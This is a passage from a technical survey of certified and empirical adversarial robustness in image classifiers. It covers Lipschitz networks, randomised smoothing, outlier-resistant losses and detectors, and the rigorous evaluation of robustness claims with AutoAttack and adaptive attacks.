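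Their network, LipNeXt, also has no convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that if the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all L2 distances only when its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

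The table shows clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The three radii are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. AOL and BRONet are Lipschitz networks, from 2022 and 2025 respectively.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
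| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The fairest comparison is between BRONet and the small LipNeXt trained without generated data, because they are about the same size. They have the same clean accuracy, but LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher at the smallest radius and 3.4 points higher at the largest. Making LipNeXt four times as large raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. AOL has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among the networks trained without generated data, though its clean accuracy is much lower.

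Generated data helped more than the new design did. It added 12 points to BRONet at 108/255, while the largest LipNeXt is only 1.3 points ahead of BRONet at that radius. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert (2025), who found that each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy in certified training on CIFAR-10. At that rate, each further 5% gain would require doubling the data again.

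On ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy is half a point above the best earlier result, BRONet's 40.7%, though Hu and colleagues describe the gain over prior work as 3 points. BRONet had only 86 million parameters but used extra generated data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier network, LiResNet.

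These guarantees are small in other norms. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an L2 radius of 36/255 contains an L∞ ball of radius only 0.09/255, about a tenth of a grey level. Certified accuracy is also far below the best accuracy measured under attack. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at an L2 radius of 0.42, while the best adversarially trained network classifies 87.3% correctly under attack at 0.5. Part of this gap may come from loose certificates and part from Lipschitz networks being less robust. Attacking LipNeXt would show how much of its robustness the certificates miss.

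### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier without knowing anything about its layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classify each copy and take a vote. The certificate applies to the classifier that uses this vote, not to the original network. If the winning class has a share p of the votes over all possible noise, the certified L2 radius is

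σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile, the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. With p = 0.9 the radius is 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst possible shape for the region of images that the network assigns to the winning class. When an attacker moves the image, its cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all regions that contain a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses the most copies is bounded by a flat surface perpendicular to the move, at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. The winning class therefore keeps more than half the copies as long as the image moves less than that distance, whatever the region's actual shape.

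Smoothing is another way to obtain a known Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues point out that the normal quantile of a class's vote share, as a function of the image, has an L2 Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. This bound comes from the noise, so it holds for any network, including a transformer.

The true vote share p is unknown, so a tester estimates a lower limit from samples. Suppose all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label and the tester accepts a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. The lower limit on p is then 0.99993 and the radius is at most 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies, the radius is at most 2.5σ. Hu and colleagues object that this takes thousands of passes per image and leaves a small risk of error, whereas a Lipschitz network gives an answer without that risk in a single pass.

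Smoothing, however, is much more accurate on ImageNet. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before passing it to a large pretrained classifier, and reported 71% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5. The two LipNeXt models with two billion parameters can't match that. One was trained for a radius of 36/255 and certifies 41.2% even at that smaller radius, while even the clean accuracy of the other, trained for a radius of 1, is 41.0%. A larger σ would extend smoothing's certified radius but hide more of the image, so σ has to suit the intended radius.

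The certified L2 radii shrink a lot when converted to L∞. With σ = 0.5 and a share of 0.99, the L2 radius of 1.16 guarantees an L∞ radius of 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.8/255 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, which has far more inputs.

Changing the kind of noise cannot remove this dependence on dimension. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar et al., 2020) covers a broad class of noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each input dimension. It proves that the largest Lp radius such noise can certify shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) for p above 2, where d is the number of input dimensions. For L∞ this is 1/√d, the same rate as for Gaussian noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang et al., 2020) gives a similar limit for any smoothing method whose certificate uses only the vote shares.

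To certify the leaderboard's L∞ radius of 4/255 on ImageNet with a vote share of 0.99, Gaussian smoothing would need an L2 radius of 6.1 and a σ of 2.6. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise of that size would hide almost everything in the picture. These limits don't apply to every classifier. L∞-distance networks need no conversion from L∞ to L2, although their certified accuracy is still low.

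## Handling outliers

A stable feature extractor limits how far a small change to an input can move its features, but it does not correct mislabeled training images or stop a classifier from choosing a class for an input that belongs to none. Solving one of these three problems does not necessarily solve the others.

Suppose a classifier assigns numbers to the class with the nearest centre. Class A's training points are 0, 1, 2 and a stray 100, and class B's are 4, 5 and 6. If the centres are means, the stray point moves A's centre to 25.75, so the classifier assigns 0, 1 and 2 to B. Using medians fixes this, because A's centre is then 1.5 and the boundary is 3.25. The classifier still assigns an input of 1,000 to B, although nothing like it was in the training data. A rule that rejects any input more than 3 away from both centres would reject the 1,000, but it does not help with small changes,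 since adding 0.1 to an input of 3.2 still changes its class from A to B.

### Bounded influence

The influence function measures how strongly a bad training point can affect a fitted model. It is the change in the model when copies of that point replace a small share ε of the training data, divided by ε, as ε shrinks to zero. *Model Selection in Kernel Based Regression using the Influence Function* illustrates this with the mean, whose influence function is unbounded, and the median, whose influence function is bounded. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, putting 1% of the data at 100 moves the mean by 1 and the median by only about 0.013.

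Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, gave conditions for bounded influence in classifiers such as support vector machines and kernel logistic regression. Their later paper on regression, *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (2007), shows why both the kernel and the loss matter. Only one term of the influence function depends on the bad point (x, y):

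−L′(y, f(x)) · S⁻¹φ(x)

Here L′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the score, φ(x) is the feature vector that the kernel gives to x, and S is a matrix of second derivatives that is the same for every bad point. With a Gaussian kernel, φ(x) always has length 1, so the influence is bounded if the slope of the loss is bounded. Logistic loss meets this condition, but square loss in regression does not, because its slope grows with the error. With a polynomial kernel, φ(x) can be arbitrarily long, so a bad point with extreme inputs can have unlimited influence even under logistic loss.

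An outlier's influence can be large even when it is bounded. If training minimises the average loss plus λ‖f‖², the loss has a slope of at most 1 and the kernel is Gaussian, then an outlier's influence on any score is at most 1/λ. With λ = 0.01, bad points making up 1% of the training data could shift a score by about 1, which may be enough to change the class.

In classification, the target is usually +1 or −1, so no label can be extremely far off. With a Gaussian kernel the scores are bounded too, so a single example has bounded influence even with square loss. The last layer of a neural network is less protected because feature vectors may have any length, although the slope of cross-entropy loss with respect to any score never exceeds 1. A mislabelled image with a feature vector of length 50 can produce a gradient in that layer 50 times as large as one with length 1. Scaling all feature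 vectors to the same length removes this difference in the last layer, but the mislabelled image can still affect the feature extractor's weights.

### Losses that resist outliers

The residual r is the difference between the target and the model's score. The table shows the slope of each loss at r, which measures how strongly a training point influences the model. All the losses except absolute loss are scaled so that this slope is close to r when r is small.

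| Loss | Formula | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | r²/2 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Absolute | \|r\| | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Huber, threshold 1 | r²/2 up to 1, then a straight line | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cauchy, width 1 | ½ log(1 + r²) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Welsch (correntropy), width 1 | 1 − exp(−r²/2) | 0.6 | 0.03 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |

Huber loss caps an outlier's influence on training, while Cauchy and Welsch losses reduce it towards zero. However, Cauchy and Welsch losses are not convex, so training can converge to a poor solution. In particular, if the model starts far from a group of correct points, training may treat them as outliers and never fit the model to them.

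Losses that downweight large residuals, such as Welsch loss, are also risky for adversarial training, which relies on perturbed images with a high loss. They downweight a large residual whether the label is wrong or the label is correct and the image was attacked. For example, if an attack pushes an image's score from +1 to −2 when the target is +1, the residual is 3. Square loss pulls the score back with a strength of 3, but Welsch loss with a strength of only 0.03.

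In *On the Robustness of Kernel Ridge Regression Using the Cauchy Loss Function*, Wen, Betken and Koolen (2025) studied regression with noise whose average size is infinite. They proved that a Gaussian kernel machine with Cauchy loss can learn from such data almost as fast as the best possible method learns under ordinary Gaussian noise. The proof assumes that the noise is symmetric and that the width of the loss is large compared with the values of the true function.

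They also compared four losses on artificial data. The table shows the mean absolute error on noise-free test points for one of their three functions. Their Pareto noise has even heavier tails than their Cauchy noise.

| Training noise | Absolute | Huber | Correntropy | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.42 | 1.04 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Cauchy | 1.41 | 1.36 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Pareto | 1.27 | 1.85 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

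The Gaussian row suggests that the fitting method, as well as the loss, contributed to these differences. Huber loss with a high threshold is just square loss, which suits Gaussian noise. Wen and colleagues tried thresholds up to 1,000, yet Huber loss had 70% higher error than Cauchy loss. They fitted the absolute and Huber models by stochastic gradient descent and the Cauchy and correntropy models by repeated weighted least squares, which probably explains much of the gap. Between the two losses fitted by least squares, Cauchy had the lower error in eight of nine combinations of function and noise.

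The weights in that method also differ from those of Cauchy loss. Wen and colleagues weight each point by its loss divided by its squared residual. At a width of 1 and a residual of 10, this gives a weight of 0.046, whereas the weight derived from the slope of Cauchy loss is 0.0099. Such an outlier therefore has nearly five times the influence it would have under true Cauchy loss.

These experiments test bad targets in regression, so they do not show how much the losses would help a neural classifier. Cross-entropy already bounds the gradient with respect to each score, as Huber loss does, so replacing it would probably help less than replacing square loss does in regression.

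### Detecting unusual inputs with Mahalanobis distance

A nearest-centre classifier picks a class no matter how far away the nearest centre is. A detector can use the same centres but reject an input if the nearest one is too far away. The Mahalanobis detector measures this distance relative to the spread of the training features, usually with one covariance matrix Σ for all classes.

The shared covariance matrix can distort the scores. Suppose that in one direction half of the classes have a variance of 1 and the other half have a variance of 9, so the shared variance is 5. A point 6 away from its nearest centre in that direction then has a squared distance of 36/5 = 7.2, whichever class the centre belongs to. But the point would be clearly unusual in a class with a variance of 1, where it is six standard deviations out, and fairly ordinary in a class with a variance of 9, where it is two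 standard deviations out.

Bad training points can also make unusual test inputs look normal. If 999 training points have a variance of 1 in some direction and one stray point lies 100 away, the estimated variance rises to about 11. A test input that was six standard deviations from the mean then appears to be only 1.8 away. An outlier-resistant loss in the last layer does not prevent this, because the covariance Σ is estimated separately and needs its own protection, such as removing extreme points before computing it.

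### Feature normalisation

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced many failures of the Mahalanobis detector to the length of the feature vectors. If features followed a normal distribution with a shared covariance matrix, their lengths would vary little within a class, but in several large image classifiers they varied widely, both within and between classes. The detector gave high outlier scores to ordinary images with long feature vectors and missed unusual images with short ones. It often missed plain black or single-colour images because they produce little activity in the network and therefore have short feature vectors.

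To fix this, they divide every feature vector by its L2 length before estimating the centres and Σ, and do the same for each test input. In SwinV2-B, an image transformer, a measure of how far the class variances differ from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12 as a result.

Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five sets of unusual images. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images. The table gives the percentage of unusual images that each detector wrongly accepted, so lower is better. The confidence column uses the highest class probability as the score.

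| Network | Confidence | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 36.5 | 31.2 | 25.0 | 21.0 |
| SwinV2-B | 43.4 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 67.8 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ViT-B16 (augreg) | 46.5 | 54.3 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| Average of all 44 | 52.7 | 48.9 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were transformers whose feature lengths already varied little. Both were trained with augreg, a mix of data augmentation and regularisation. One network with an unusually large improvement, from 95.5% to 44.5%, accounts for about 1.2 points of the average improvement.

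Normalisation also fixed the Mahalanobis detector's failures on simple synthetic images. The detector failed a test if it wrongly accepted at least 10% of the images. Without normalisation, it failed five of the 17 tests with one network, ten with another and fourteen with a third. With normalisation, it passed all 17 with all three networks.

Even so, the best network in the study still accepted 17.7% of the unusual images. Some of these acceptances may have been correct, because most of the five test sets contain a few images that do belong to ImageNet classes. On NINCO, whose makers removed such images, normalisation helped more, by 10.9 points on average.

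Normalisation discards a feature vector's length, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) become identical. It can also make features less stable under attack, because it can stretch small changes near a feature vector z by a factor of 1/‖z‖, which is large when z is short. Müller and Hein tested natural and synthetic images but not adversarially perturbed ones, so their results do not settle how much this instability matters.

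### Nearest-neighbour distance

A nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance from an input's features to the k-th closest training point, and makes no assumption about the shape of a class. If the features of a class form a ring, an input at the centre of the ring has a Mahalanobis distance of zero from the class mean but is far from every training point. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first also prevents a single stray training point from making the region around it look ordinary.

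In Müller and Hein's experiments, this flexibility did not help on ImageNet. Although the nearest-neighbour detector also used normalised features, it accepted 14 percentage points more of the unusual images than the normalised Mahalanobis detector did. On CIFAR-100, across eight networks, it accepted slightly fewer unusual images than the ordinary Mahalanobis detector (50.9% against 52.5%) but more than the normalised one (44.1%).

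Neighbour distance is more predictable under attack than Mahalanobis distance. If the features move by r, the distance to the k-th neighbour changes by at most r. Mahalanobis distance can change by r/s, where s is the standard deviation in the direction where the features vary least. With s = 0.001, a feature change of 0.01 can change the Mahalanobis distance by 10.

### Radial basis units and rejection

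A radial basis unit responds most strongly at its centre and more weakly further away, for example as exp(−d) at distance d. A classifier with one such unit per class can reject an input if all the responses are low. Ordinary class probabilities cannot replace this check, because they depend only on the relative sizes of the responses. If an input is at distances of 100 and 105 from two classes, normalising exp(−100) and exp(−105) to sum to 1 gives the nearer class a probability of 99.3%, even though both responses are almost zero.

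Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, put this kind of layer on top of a small convolutional network for MNIST. The extractor produces ten features, z. Each class k has its own matrix A_k and offset b_k, and its distance is

d_k = ‖A_kᵀz + b_k‖₁

In the attacked version, A_kᵀz + b_k has two entries. The network picks the class with the smallest distance and rejects the input if that distance exceeds a threshold T. Training reduces the distance to the correct class and increases the distances to the other classes until they reach a set margin.

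The two-entry version of Habib Zadeh and colleagues' classifier does not keep the region of each class finite, although they argue that radial basis units do. Its matrix A_k turns ten features into two numbers, so z can move in at least eight independent directions without changing d_k. For example, if A_k uses only the first two features, changing the third from 0 to 1,000 does not make an input look less like class k. Their version with ordinary distances to a centre has finite regions, but its clean accuracy was 98.4% instead of 99.2%.

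They ran three targeted attacks on the first 100 test images, with each of the nine wrong classes as a target. The table shows how many of the nine targets the attacks reached on average. An attack counts as successful only if the network does not reject the result. "With noise" means they added random noise to the training images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | One sign step | Repeated sign steps | Gradient direction |
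|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary, with noise | 99.1% | 2.18 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| Radial basis | 98% | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.60 |
| Radial basis, with noise | 98% | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Radial basis, with noise, lower T | 95% | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

When trained without noise, the radial basis network was easier to fool with iterative attacks than the ordinary network, although the successful changes to its inputs were more than three times as large. Adding noise in training and lowering the threshold made the attacks much less successful. The comparison gives the radial basis network an advantage because the ordinary network could not reject inputs.

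The attacks used a software package's default settings, and none took the rejection rule into account. An adaptive attack would minimise d_j for a wrong class j and stop once d_j was below T and smaller than every other distance. Targeted attacks come fairly close to this, because raising the score of class j also brings the input nearer to that class. Untargeted attacks only push the input away from its own class, which often leads to rejection, so their low success rates are weak evidence of robustness.

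There are also signs of gradient masking. For some attacks, the network's confidence in the original images averaged more than 10¹⁰⁰ times its confidence in the successful adversarial ones. Confidences that small can round to zero. Attacking the distances d_k directly would avoid the problem.

L-BFGS, a stronger attack that searches for a small change that reaches the target class, could usually fool the network. When both networks were trained with noise, the average change had an L2 length of about 3.2 for this network, at 98% clean accuracy, compared with 2.1 for the ordinary one. Habib Zadeh and colleagues point out that some of the altered images looked like the target digit. But when they lowered the threshold T, the average length fell to 3.0. The shortest successful changes could not have become shorter, because every image that passes the lower threshold also passes the higher one.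 Either the attack missed shorter changes, or the average leaves out images on which it failed.

### Perturbed outliers and rejected ordinary inputs

An attacker can target the detector itself. If an unusual input lies at feature distance D from the nearest centre and the threshold is T, its features must move by at least D − T before the detector accepts it. As with the margin, dividing D − T by the extractor's Lipschitz constant gives the guaranteed radius in input space. With D = 10, T = 4 and a constant of 500, the radius is only 0.012.

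Habib Zadeh and colleagues tested this on 200 images of random grey noise, using L-BFGS to alter each one so that it was classified as a chosen digit. The average change had an L2 length of about 0.5 for the ordinary network, 1.1 for the radial basis network trained without noise, and 2.6 for the most resistant version. The ordinary network was easier to fool because it assigns every image to some class, so the attack only had to change the class. Even a change of 2.6 corresponds to 0.094 per pixel, slightly less than the standard deviation of the noise already in the image.

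The reverse attack, making an ordinary input look unusual, is often easier. Suppose a network has 1,024 features and each class follows a normal distribution. A typical input then lies at a Mahalanobis distance of about 32 from its class centre, because small deviations in many directions add up. The threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs is about 33.2, so the detector will reject a typical input after an attacker moves it less than 4% further out.

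Most of the untargeted attacks on the radial basis network ended in rejection, which Habib Zadeh and colleagues regard as harmless. That is reasonable if a person can check the occasional rejected image, but not if an attacker can trigger thousands of rejections or if the system has to act immediately. Tests should therefore report correct answers, wrong answers and rejections separately. Attackers have also broken several detectors designed to catch adversarial examples (see the discussion of failed geometric defences).

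### Which distance suits which problem

For bad training data, the relevant distance is the residual. Huber loss is a good first choice for regression because it is convex and limits the influence of each residual. Cauchy loss is worth trying if some targets are very wrong. Either loss should be used with a bounded kernel or feature vectors of limited length, since the loss alone cannot limit the influence of extreme inputs.

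For unusual test inputs, Mahalanobis distance on normalised features has the best evidence among the distances here. A few networks do better without normalisation, so it helps to compare both versions on a sample of known outliers. Neighbour distance is a good alternative when classes have irregular shapes or there are too few training points to estimate the covariance matrix Σ.

For small adversarial changes, the relevant distance is the one that limits the attacker in input space, and the defence has to make the feature extractor stable under that distance. A system that faces all three problems needs all three measures, and its tests should include attacks that push outliers below the rejection threshold and attacks that push ordinary inputs above it.

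## Testing a robustness claim

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. An unfair comparison can do the same, for example if only one of two models had extra training. To avoid both problems, a tester should first set the terms of the comparison, then run three kinds of attack in order: attacks that follow the model's gradients, attacks that don't, and an attack designed for the model. The tester should then report robust accuracy over the whole range of perturbation radii.

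### Settling the terms

Before testing, the tester should fix the threat model, including the norm, the radii and what the attacker knows, and choose the test images. Otherwise, the tester can try several threat models and report the most favourable. If two models are equally robust, and each of five independent comparisons has a 5% chance of showing a spurious difference, there is a 23% chance that at least one will. Testers usually assume a white-box attacker, who has the full model, including its weights. If the model can reject inputs, the tester should also decide in advance whether a rejection counts as an error.

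The tester should change one component at a time. Suppose a network has 50% robust accuracy, and adding a new last layer and extra training raises this to 54%. If the extra training gives 53% with the old layer, the new layer accounts for only about one point. Wang's comparison of last layers lacked this control.

The two models should also have similar clean accuracy, because many methods gain robust accuracy by reducing clean accuracy. Bunzel points out that the RobustBench leaderboard lists no ordinary networks, so it does not show how much each defence lowers clean accuracy. If the two models' clean accuracies differ, the tester can adjust a setting, such as the strength of a penalty, until they match, or plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy for several settings of each model.

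Both models also need the same amount of tuning. Suppose results vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, and the settings make no real difference. The best of 40 runs will be about 2.2 points above the average, and the best of five about 1.2 points above it. A tester who chooses settings on the test images therefore gives the more heavily tuned method a one-point advantage that is due only to chance.

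### AutoAttack

PGD can fail because of a badly chosen step size or loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to flip:

1. APGD with cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step of twice the radius. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled.
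2. APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine target classes, using a linear approximation of the boundary.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients. It may query the model 5,000 times per image.

The first three use 100 steps per run. An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks.

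The DLR loss addresses a weakness of cross-entropy. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores and the image is correctly classified, the untargeted version is

DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

With scores of 10, 8 and 3, this is −2/7, or −0.29. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the predicted class nor the DLR loss. But the gap between the top two scores is now 200, so the runner-up's probability is about e⁻²⁰⁰, which a computer using single precision rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then becomes zero and the attack cannot move. (The targeted DLR loss needs at least four classes. With two, the plain difference between the scores does the job.)

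Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 models without random components. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table gives percentage accuracy for four of the models on CIFAR-10, at an L∞ radius of about 8/255.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
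|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

Each attack can fail badly on some model. The cross-entropy attack missed nearly all adversarial examples on the second and third models, and FAB found none on the fourth. The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, replacing the best fixed-step PGD with APGD lowered average accuracy from 54.8% to 54.0% with cross-entropy loss. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it to 48.5%.

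### What RobustBench standardises

The maintainers of RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) run AutoAttack themselves on every model, at one fixed radius for each dataset and norm. The leaderboard marks models trained on extra data, which improves both clean and robust accuracy. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard records that result too.

A model must meet three conditions to enter the RobustBench leaderboard. Its gradients must generally be non-zero, it must always give the same output for the same input, and it must not solve an optimisation problem while making a prediction. Croce and colleagues argue that models that break these conditions often make gradient attacks harder without being much more robust, and that no standard test is reliable for all of them. Randomised smoothing provides robustness certificates but breaks the second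 condition, so a model's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence that it lacks robustness.

A model can meet the conditions and still have its robust accuracy overestimated. Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% for the network in the last row of the table, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished.

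### Similarities that round to zero

Distance-based models have a rounding problem of their own. A Gaussian similarity at distance 20 with a length scale of 1 is exp(−20²/2), or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in single precision, a common number format for neural networks, is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The gradient of the similarity with respect to the input x is

K(x, c) · (c − x) / σ²

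where c is the stored point, and this is zero too. PGD then stays at its starting point however many steps it takes.

In single precision, a Gaussian similarity rounds to zero beyond about 14 length scales, and in double precision beyond about 39. A Laplacian similarity stays nonzero up to about 100 length scales in single precision, because its exponent grows linearly with distance instead of quadratically.

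If every similarity rounded to zero, all classes would tie and the fault would show up in clean accuracy. The fault stays hidden in two situations. In the first, the program picks the class by comparing distances but computes the attack's loss from similarities. In the second, the input is close enough to its own class to have a non-zero similarity to it, but its similarities to all other classes round to zero. The gradient then points away from the correct class but contains no information about where the other classes are.

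When similarities round to zero, the best solution is to attack the logarithm of the score. With one centre per class, the log-score is −r²/2σ², where r is the input's distance from the centre. Suppose an input lies at distance 20 from its own class centre and 21 from a rival, the centres are 5 apart, and σ is 1. Both similarities round to zero in single precision, so a gradient attack on them would find nothing at any radius. The log-scores are −200 and −220.5. Their gap is 20.5 and the gradient of the gap has length 5, so an L2 perturbation of 20.5/5 = 4.1 reaches the boundary.

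If a class score is a sum of many similarities, the program should subtract the largest exponent before taking exponentials and add it back after taking the logarithm of the sum. For exponents of −200 and −202, the result is −200 + log(1 + e⁻²), or −199.87. Kernel machines also have negative weights, so the tester can sum the positive and negative contributions separately and attack the difference between the logarithms of their magnitudes, which has the same sign as the original score.

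Rescaling works only if it happens before the rounding, because multiplying a similarity that has already become zero leaves it at zero. When Croce and Hein attacked the model in the second row of the table using PGD on the cross-entropy loss, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the model's scores by a constant before computing the loss restored the gradients and gave a much more accurate result.

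The third option is to attack a surrogate, a similar model that is easier to attack, and then run the perturbed images through the original model. For example, a surrogate with a length scale of 5 gives a similarity of e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, at distance 20, which is large enough for an attack to follow. Wang's tests of the distance layer used surrogates in this way. Any image that fools the original model is a valid adversarial example, however it was made, but a failure to fool it may only mean that the two models are too different.

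### Gradient-free and transfer attacks

Gradient-free methods such as Square Attack still work when gradients are useless, but they are usually weaker than gradient-based attacks when gradients are informative. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 53.1% accuracy under Square Attack, nine points more than under the full AutoAttack. High accuracy under a gradient-free attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

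A transfer attack tests a model on images perturbed to fool a different model, called the source. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for robust networks transferred poorly to ordinary ones, while every other combination of robust and ordinary networks transferred well. An ordinary network is therefore the safer source when the tester doesn't know whether the model under test is robust. To compare two last layers on the same feature extractor, the tester should also try each layer's adversarial images on the other.

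### Signs of gradient masking

Three patterns in the results suggest that gradients are misleading the attack.

- A gradient-free or transfer attack does better than white-box attacks. In Croce and Hein's tests on MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest single attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine models. This fits the masking that Tramèr and Boneh found in MNIST networks.
- Accuracy stays high at huge radii. At an L∞ radius of 0.5, no classifier can beat guessing, which gives 10% with ten equally common classes. If a test reports 40%, the attack has failed.
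- More steps make no difference. Ten steps should flip clearly more images than one, unless the radius is very small. A lack of change between 100 and 1,000 steps is less suspicious, because the loss in ordinary PGD levels off after a few steps on most models.

A model can show none of these signs and still resist all the attacks for the wrong reason. Counting the gradient entries that are exactly zero also helps, because it reveals the rounding problem in one pass through the data.

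Masking may also appear by chance in a standard training method. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that minimises

loss on the clean image + β × (difference between the predictions for the clean and perturbed images)

where β sets the weight on robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some training runs end with a much higher accuracy under PGD on validation images than under AutoAttack on test images. Gradient masking would explain such a gap, because AutoAttack does not rely on the cross-entropy gradient alone.

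One way to check a run for masking is to measure how close PGD has come to a local maximum of the loss. For an L∞ attack this measure is

ε‖g‖₁ − g·δ

where g is the gradient at the perturbed image and δ is the perturbation. It is zero if every pixel has already moved by the full ε in the direction of its gradient. A large value means that the gradient at the end of the attack still calls for a different perturbation, as happens on a rugged loss surface.

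Gradient masking is a particular danger when someone trains several networks and keeps the one with the highest PGD accuracy, because masking can inflate that accuracy and make a masked network more likely to be chosen. Comparing the networks by their AutoAttack accuracy on a few hundred validation images would avoid this. The original TRADES network does not seem to be badly affected. Croce and Hein measured its robust accuracy at 53.1%, against a reported 56.4%.

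### Adaptive attacks

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of the defence and no limits except the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. The paper compares this final test to evaluation on test data, which should not guide the design.

Trying an adaptive attack is not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, although nearly all the designers had tried one. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack is therefore a minimum test, as Croce and Hein say.

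An adaptive attack on a distance-based model should start from the rule that decides the class. If the model picks the class with the nearest centre, the attack can minimise the distance to a rival centre minus the distance to the true one. It should try every rival, because the closest centre in feature space may not be the easiest to reach by changing pixels. If the model rejects distant inputs, the attack must also avoid rejection. If the model selects neighbours, the attack can replace the hard selection with smooth weights and check the results on the original model. For models with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step, and AutoAttack then reduced accuracy to more than 10 points below the reported figure for seven of nine such models.

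The final figure should combine all attacks image by image, not take the lowest of the separate accuracies.

### Minimum-norm attacks and the whole curve

PGD and APGD look for any adversarial example within a fixed radius. A minimum-norm attack looks for the closest one and records its distance, so a single run gives robust accuracy at every radius. Here are the distances that two such attacks might find for four correctly classified images:

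| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
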